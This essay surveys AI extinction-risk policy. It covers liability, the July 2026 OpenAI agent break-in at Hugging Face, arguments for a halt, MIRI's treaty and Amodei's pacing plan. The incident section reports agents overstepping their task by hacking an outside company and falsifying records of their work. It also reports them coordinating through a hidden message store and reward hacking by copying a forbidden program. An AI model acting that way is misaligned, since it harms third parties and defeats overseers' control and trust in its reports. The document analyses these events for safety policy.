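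An accident that kills 8 billion people does 8,000 times as much harm as one that kills a million, but the company's owners lose no more. If the company could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction through a delay that cost it $15 billion, owners who considered only money would refuse, even though the delay's value to humanity would be over 50,000 times its cost.

The calculation is too simple in several ways. Most obviously, it ignores that the owners and staff would die too. If the company has a million shareholders and their lives count at the same rate, their expected loss rises from $10 billion to $110 billion, and they would now pay for the delay. That is still only about one part in 7,300 of the expected loss to everyone. The calculation also leaves out the family and conscience of a chief executive who fears extinction. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, which is hard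 to explain if the people who build these systems care only about money.

The $800 trillion comes to $100,000 for every person alive, which is more than most people could pay. But even a figure a hundred times smaller would be 800 times the owners' financial loss. A more serious complication is that the owners may think a rival would build the same machine anyway, in which case their delay adds less safety than the example assumes. So self-interest gives companies a reason to avoid extinction, but a far weaker one than the harm would warrant.

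Insurance can cover some AI accidents, but not human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as the amount of damages that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part, and treats existential risks as obviously uninsurable. For large disasters with survivors, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the precedent of nuclear power. It proposes that AI developers be liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and be required to insure against that liability. Governments have also acted as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents and terrorism. But as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out, a government would also be unable to pay damages for an existential catastrophe.

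Weil makes the most developed attempt to get around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that courts make companies pay for the expected cost of a catastrophe before one happens. When a company's AI causes a small harm that could have been part of something much worse, the court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation, to reflect the uninsurable risk the company had run.

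With the figures above, the company still could not pay the full award. If near misses have probability *q*, the award has to be *pD*/*q* to make the company bear the whole expected harm. Even if a near miss were certain, a 1% risk of extinction would require an award of $800 trillion, 800 times the company's value. A $1 trillion company could pay in full only if extinction were at least 80,000 times less likely than a near miss. The threat of ruin would still give the company a strong reason to prevent near misses. But in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might work to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe itself. He would tie the punitive award closely to how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large one. Courts would have to estimate that relationship, and nobody has yet shown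 how. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

People have cited a July 2026 incident at OpenAI as evidence for both kinds of risk. The company was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of *agents*, which are copies of a model that each work on a task over many steps. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called the "flag". OpenAI left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

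Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

The agents communicated by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

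METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face for data they hoped would help them fool the scoring program, whereas early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had described the attack as a search for the answers to the test. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

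Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined in anyway. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

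The damage was limited. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion a day later. It then shut down the main model involved and later paused some of its training.

People can learn from a survivable failure only if they recognize it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of the problem. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In late June, staff traced a security alert to the same hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package store, and OpenAI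 repaired it and resumed testing.

### Containment or misalignment

Many security specialists think OpenAI simply failed to contain a hacking program. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of machines with intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. Lawfare makes a similar complaint, describing OpenAI's first disclosure as an apology that doubles as an advertisement. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, security researcher Joshua Saxe says OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the agents' moves as familiar and only their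 speed and autonomy as new.

OpenAI's follow-up tests give this reading some support. Adding the instructions and controls that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. Monitoring software that OpenAI already had but had not switched on for these tests would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

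The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also treats the incident as an ordinary failure, but for a different reason. It uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that complex systems will have accidents even when managed flawlessly, which is hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's claim that competent engineers would have prevented this one. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. That failure led to the first emergency response team for computer security, though a wider network took more than a decade to build. On this view, people should welcome failures that do little damage and are easy to understand, because they prepare institutions for worse ones.

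Others read the incident as misalignment that did little damage only because the agents could not do more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities "could have caused catastrophic damage". Amodei worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees no guarantee that the next incident will end the same way and warns of consequences far graver than a cyber breach (CNAS, 2026).

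The strongest evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's analysis of training. Complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training rewarded some of them. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't supposed to see. It found a security flaw, copied the original and received a high score. Better security around the test environment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the habits that made them try to get out.

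OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its public post, but its technical report, published the same day, describes it as an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. Amodei has observed that similar but less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own, which counts against calling this one an outlier.

The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI blames both missing safeguards and misaligned behavior, but they differ on what would count as a sufficient fix. A hundredfold reduction is impressive for one agent but less so for a very large group. If, for illustration, 5% of agents would attack infrastructure without the extra controls, 0.05% would do so with them. Among 20,000 agents that is still ten, and in July a single agent started the message board that hundreds later used. The engineering fix also depends on the people who build the container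 understanding its weak points better than the system inside does. They didn't in July, when the agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and it would be much less safe to assume they would with a superintelligence.

### Whether the two risks lie on one scale

Some people treat accidents and loss of control as degrees of the same thing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents from the summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 on a scale of loss of control. Amodei's view also implies a continuum, since he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, which is also how engineers think about smaller failures.

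The causes seem to lie on a continuum. The July incident was a case of reward hacking, the problem that the 2016 paper illustrated with a robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing a mess. It also resembled the third step of the extinction argument, since the agents gathered passwords, access and information that would be useful for many purposes. They did not put self-preservation above everything else, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. This is consistent with Bostrom's view that self-preservation is a means to an end, because an agent that had already lost its chance of a good score had little reason to preserve itself. But their behavior shows that people can't predict what an AI will do from his list of convergent goals alone.

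A system somewhat more capable than July's would probably do somewhat more damage, and people could still respond. In the extinction scenario, however, AI reaches a level of capability at which people can no longer stop it, and better safeguards and lessons from past accidents would then be no help. Nobody knows where that level is, and a series of ever larger accidents would not necessarily reveal it in advance. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects this premise. It analyzes accidents and misalignment together, considers the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and expects humans to remain in control.

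Ordinary AI accidents can show that training produces unwanted aims, how often it does so in present systems, and whether a particular remedy works on them, but they can't show that a much more capable system would have the same aims or that such a system will exist. The fact that no extinction has happened is also weak evidence of safety, because no one would be left to observe it if one had.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence can't be used to estimate how often a medical chatbot will recommend the wrong dose, and the chatbot is no safer if they are wrong. A company therefore needs to test for ordinary accidents whatever it believes about extinction.

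Investigators could still learn more from the July incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want to know after such a failure, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs encouraged the behavior, and whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. METR's August investigation covered none of these questions, and its staff could not run the main model themselves. A direct experiment would put such a model in a sealed simulation where it could score well only by injuring people. If the model injured them, that would be strong evidence of the kind of indifference that the extinction argument requires. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since a capable model might refuse only because it had recognized the test.

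## The view that development should stop

Because tests can't yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, some researchers conclude that companies should not build one until people understand such systems far better. They want a *halt*, which means stopping work on more capable systems for a long or indefinite period. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

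*How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, by Soares, presents two different arguments for a halt. Soares thinks that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He calls the belief in at least a 10% chance of extinction a "slightly weaker version" of this, but the two views differ more than he suggests. To justify a halt, people who expect almost certain death and people who expect a one-in-ten chance of it have to assume different things about what people would lose from a halt and whether it would end.

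### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first attempt to fail

Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its position, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". According to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, Soares puts the chance of extinction in less than a decade at above 50% and has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. His estimate includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time, so he could still think extinction almost certain if somebody does.

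This confidence starts from the claim that companies grow AI instead of designing it, so the AI ends up with aims they did not choose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, supports the claim by citing easier problems that companies have failed to solve. Users can still get models to produce output that the developers tried to prevent, and models exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

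None of this would be fatal if developers could correct their mistakes, but with a superintelligence they could not. Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to show how little time there might be to learn. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence.

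Having only one attempt at a safe design greatly lowers the chance of success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If failures were survivable, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With *s* at 20%, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of success, even if nobody learned from the failures. With only one attempt, there is a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance that everyone dies.

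That makes extinction likely, but it is nearly certain only if *s* is close to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is, because they think even slight concern for people is almost as hard to instill as full alignment. They are right only if training almost always misses its target, and by so much that the AI gives no weight to human survival.

### Amodei's objection

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei disputed the pessimists' argument that training will lead AI to seek power. As he describes it, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the model learns to seek power whatever the task. He calls this a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about those systems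 turn out to be wrong.

He objects more specifically that the story assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated than this. During *pre-training*, when a model learns from a vast body of human writing, it picks up many humanlike motivations and characters, which Amodei calls personas. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than installing a new goal.

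Amodei accepts that misalignment is a real risk. He writes that a model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to eliminate the other players. But he denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable.

Yudkowsky has argued that the number of aims hardly matters. For example, a system might have a million units of resources and two aims. Spending *x* units on the first is worth 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, which soon levels off, while spending *y* units on the second is worth √*y*, which keeps rising. The best split gives about 7.6 units to the first aim and the rest to the second, so the system would appear to an observer to have only the second aim.

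The example also supports Amodei's position, though. If the aim that levels off were human survival, the AI would still devote 7.6 units in a million to it. That share is more than 10,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the complaint about single-mindedness, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a model trained on human writing picks up some concern for humans.

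Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called Amodei's description of the pessimists a straw man. He wrote that power is useful to a system with complicated goals, especially one that isn't yet sure what it will finally want. An AI guided by rules or by an ideal of virtue could also find good reasons to gain power. He expects the psychological complexity of present models to disappear, because he sees it as a way of coping with limited ability, and he says that people also become more purely effective in a field as they master it. The comparison is limited, because mastering chess makes a player waste fewer moves but doesn't simplify what she wants from the rest of her life.

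Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought it relied too heavily on present models. He argued that once AI systems do most AI research, a year could bring many years' worth of progress, perhaps decades, and the methods used to build AI could differ greatly from today's. The resulting systems would probably be very good at pursuing long-range goals, and people would struggle to supervise work they couldn't understand. If he is right, Anthropic's findings about personas are weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

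Greenblatt estimates about a 40% chance that misaligned AI takes over, including some outcomes in which many humans survive. He also sees some hope that AI systems could speed up safety research before the danger peaks. In his reply, he therefore argues that the risk is high, but not that extinction is nearly certain. Amodei's objection also allows for a serious risk. Scher and colleagues note that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

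### Why some would stop for a 10% risk

Aaron Scher and his colleagues think development should stop even if the risk is at the bottom of Amodei's range. Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that 10% is about the median view among AI researchers in one survey. He and his colleagues point out that society takes strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, compared with four for a risk 200 times less likely with a death toll a million times smaller.

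This argument strongly supports precautions, but it doesn't directly justify a halt. Countries with nuclear plants, for example, generally license and inspect them. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because regulators can license only what they know how to check, and nobody knows how to align such a system. If researchers found a reliable check, the case for a ban instead of licensing would be much weaker.

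In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% and says that the time to pause is now. In remarks that Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* relays from the British newspaper the Express, he explains that years of thought had left him with a range of 10% to 90%, and that taking the middle seemed honest. He expects the risk to stay in that range until humanity has either survived or died out.

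The argument depends more on the lower end of the range than on the midpoint, which is a convention. If the risk will not fall below 10% before the decisive moment, and 10% is enough to justify stopping, there is no reason to wait. Irving says that the basic disagreements about AI won't be resolved until it is too late to change course. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in his January essay that much stronger government action might eventually be warranted, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had then. In Irving's view, waiting for such evidence is likely to fail in exactly the cases where it matters. However, he has to accept that the same uncertainty applies to whether a pause would help.

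### What each argument assumes about the benefits

Let *V* be the value of a superintelligence that turns out well and *L* the loss from extinction, and count a world that never builds one as zero. Building now, at a risk *p* of extinction, is worth

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*.

The choice can be compared using the probability *p* that building AI causes extinction, the loss *L* if it does, and the benefit *V* if it doesn't. If a permanent halt is assigned a value of zero, halting is the better choice when *V* is less than *pL*/(1 − *p*). Building therefore makes sense at a 95% risk only if *V* is more than 19 times *L*, and at a 10% risk only if *V* is more than a ninth of *L*.

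Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore largely ignore the benefits forgone, such as cures, because no one would be alive to receive them. Someone who would stop for a 10% risk can't ignore them, because by their own estimate the technology had a 90% chance of going well. To support a halt, they have to believe that it would lower the risk and that it would be temporary.

Let *q* be the risk that remains after the halt and *r* the chance that the halt never ends. The halt is then worth

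(1 − *r*)[(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*].

Suppose *V* equals *L*, and waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. Building now is worth 0.8*L* and the halt 0.96(1 − *r*)*L*, so the halt is better only if the chance that it lasts forever is below about 17%. If nobody learned anything by waiting and the risk stayed at 10%, no halt would be worthwhile. With a starting risk of 95%, building now is worth −0.9*L*, and even a permanent halt would be better. These figures leave out the people who would die during the wait, whose deaths are the basis of Bostrom's reply to the case for delay.

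### Whether a halt would ever end

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Grace is a co-founder of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey that Scher cited. She compares people who worry about such a long halt to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She also thinks the objection assumes that people alive today are so much more capable of acting than their successors that keeping the decision with them is worth huge sacrifices.

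Grace applies the same reasoning to bad regulation. She thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. A badly designed rule would often just slow development by accident, which she considers much the same as regulating too much.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest dry up, because recent progress depends on a surge of investment and investors are easily scared off. Restarting development would then be hard. Wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies," and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

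But wolajacy also expects Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, to continue at the pace of general progress. Each year of an AI winter would then make it cheaper to start again, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent halt. Scher and colleagues at MIRI instead fear that a halt will become harder to enforce as chips spread and training methods improve.

Grace's argument is weaker on who would decide to resume development. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Scientists may take decades to agree on what would count as proof, and the public might withhold support for reasons unrelated to extinction.

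Even a solution to alignment might not satisfy some supporters of a halt. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz objects to plans in which well-meaning AIs end up running the world, and the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Grace is probably right that a halt would not last forever, but it could outlast most people alive today, and for them the difference between a long halt and a permanent one would not matter.

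### The agreement MIRI proposes

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft of an international agreement to halt development. The halt would last until the critical alignment problems were solved, potentially for decades. They give no end date because they consider alignment research too undeveloped, and the problem too hard, for anyone to promise a solution by a given time. They want the halt to begin before AI systems can automate AI research, because such automation could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

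The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. The main rule would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
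| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods allow later models to do more with the same computation. To slow those improvements, they would also ban some research into training methods, which may be the hardest part of the proposal to enforce because ideas are easier to hide than data centers.

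Inspectors would first have to find the world's AI chips. The coalition would search for them using intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers, and would track new chips as they left the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the prohibited level but about a week to reach the monitored level. The cap is therefore a much better defense against large secret projects than against small ones.

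Soares would exempt narrower work such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK. A limit on training size would allow much of this work, because specialized models usually need far less computation than general ones. Scher and colleagues still acknowledge substantial drawbacks. The agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities and America's lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also open some paths to authoritarian control, though they think fewer than the present course would. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

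Countries that refused to join would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their development of superintelligence if necessary. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that data centers in countries that broke such limits should be "destroyed by air strike", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Anyone who thinks the extinction risk is small will find it hard to accept the resulting risk of war.

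Amodei doubted in January that an agreement could work. He could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, because the technology has so much economic and military value and enforcement is so weak. Greenblatt answered that the two sides could verify a deal to slow down, and that some versions would be very easy to enforce, such as one in which each side destroys a large fraction of its chips. He agreed that governments currently lack the will.

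### Why one company's withdrawal is not enough

Scher and colleagues insist that a halt cover every country because they expect that if one developer stops, the next will carry on. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A single company that stopped would have even less effect if it had a close rival at home. The delay would last only until the rival caught up, which is far less than the decades that alignment might take.

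Competition also puts the first company to halt or slow down at a disadvantage. Rodriguez observes that in any week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over that company's customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

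Some supporters of a global halt argue that pressing individual companies to stop could backfire. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz attributes this view to the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks a worldwide pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. Without a pause, Alexander argues, survival would depend on how well the companies still developing AI handled alignment, and a campaign for the most worried companies and employees to quit would leave the work to people who worried less. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

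Irving (2026) thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, so it could start without waiting for an agreement, and it would move staff to alignment and existing products instead of dismissing them. If nobody followed, it would resume training. Irving admits that such a promise is not easy to obtain, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

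## The view that companies should slow down but not stop

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, though neither wanted to stop. They favor *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. Like supporters of a halt, they believe that extra time would make AI safer, but they expect to need much less of it, and they think companies can learn what they need to know while they continue building.

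### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

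The signers wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and forms of governance that a deliberate slowdown would require. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatures therefore don't show that 1,300 insiders wanted to slow down that summer, since people can want the option of a slowdown while hoping never to need it.

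After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that companies may have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is a good reason to delay a model skilled at hacking, because people can use the time to fix their software. It applies less well to a superintelligence, because nobody knows what a society hardened against one would look like.

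In September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asks the companies to work together until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei had long argued that a company could reduce the risk by investing heavily in safety while it competed. In September 2026 he wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that this was no longer enough, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought could have become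 a catastrophe if the agents had been more capable.

The two reasons for slowing down, rapid progress and misbehaving models, are stronger together. Slower progress would give developers time to study and correct the misbehavior of one generation of models before building the next, and faster progress would be less frightening if models behaved well. Amodei thinks that models now have a serious fault and that developers have less and less time to repair it.

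Amodei still believes that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can examine how those habits arise. If a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

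Amodei's comparison with bacteria can also be used against him. A superintelligence may differ from the models of 2026 as much as they differ from those of 2023, in which case lessons learned now might be of little use. His best answer is that deception and cheating have already appeared, whereas in 2023 researchers would have had to guess at them. Some lessons will therefore probably carry over, but it is unclear how many, and supporters of a halt expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems that humanity could no longer correct.

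According to The Indian Express, Amodei would have companies use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on giving models human values, and test models for longer. They would also advance *interpretability*, the science of what happens inside an AI model.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

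1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer lets an outside team work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
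3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without them, rivals and the public would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down. With China, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and work toward a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

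On 30 November he published a second part, which proposes five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes each of them.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risk before they release a frontier model, and also when they begin to train it or use it internally. They disclose serious incidents. |
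| Testing and auditing | A government body or an authorized third party tests models and audits companies. Authorities can block a model's training, internal use or release if it poses an unacceptable risk to society. |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees. |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Regulators can extend the wait. |
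| Standards that rise with capability | Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that does not meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability. |

The speed limit is the newest idea of these. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The required wait between models stays the same length however fast the research becomes. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and AI eventually does the research almost instantly. A company could still go through only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. The rule adds little delay while research is slow, since a company that would take a year to build its next model anyway would lose at most three months.

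Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which it may use a new model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe to use internally. By the same arithmetic, 14 days would allow up to 26 generations a year. The trial may show whether a company can organize its work around a wait, but a wait of this length would do little to slow a very fast process.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

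Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the right choices can make that chance very small.

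Mowshowitz calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by doing their jobs very well and adding moderate caution. He agrees that careless developers could make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts the same will hold for superintelligence without arguing for it. Amodei also doesn't explain why Anthropic would find out in time if he were wrong.

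That last gap matters most because a promise to stop is useful only if the company can recognize the evidence that should make it stop. A capable model that has learned to hide its faults would produce reassuring evidence. Amodei lists interpretability, which could expose such a model, among the things companies need more time to develop, so they can't rely on it yet.

Mowshowitz also disputes Amodei's "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic competes at the frontier and its good practices spread to rivals. Amodei tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies often become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but thinks that by staying in front, Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't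 think the spread of its practices makes up for the race.

He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a halt depends on China. If Amodei would welcome such a pause, his disagreement with MIRI is largely about politics. If he would still oppose it, he must believe that the benefits and the prospects for safety justify going ahead even without competition.

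Mowshowitz supports several of the five principles but worries about enforcement. A company determined to mislead regulators could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also says that companies have not given their embedded evaluators access to everything employees can see, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the step meant to make the other promises verifiable is weaker than Amodei described.

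### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay than a year or two. This nonprofit, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends badly. *AI 2040* describes what the group's members would like to happen instead. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

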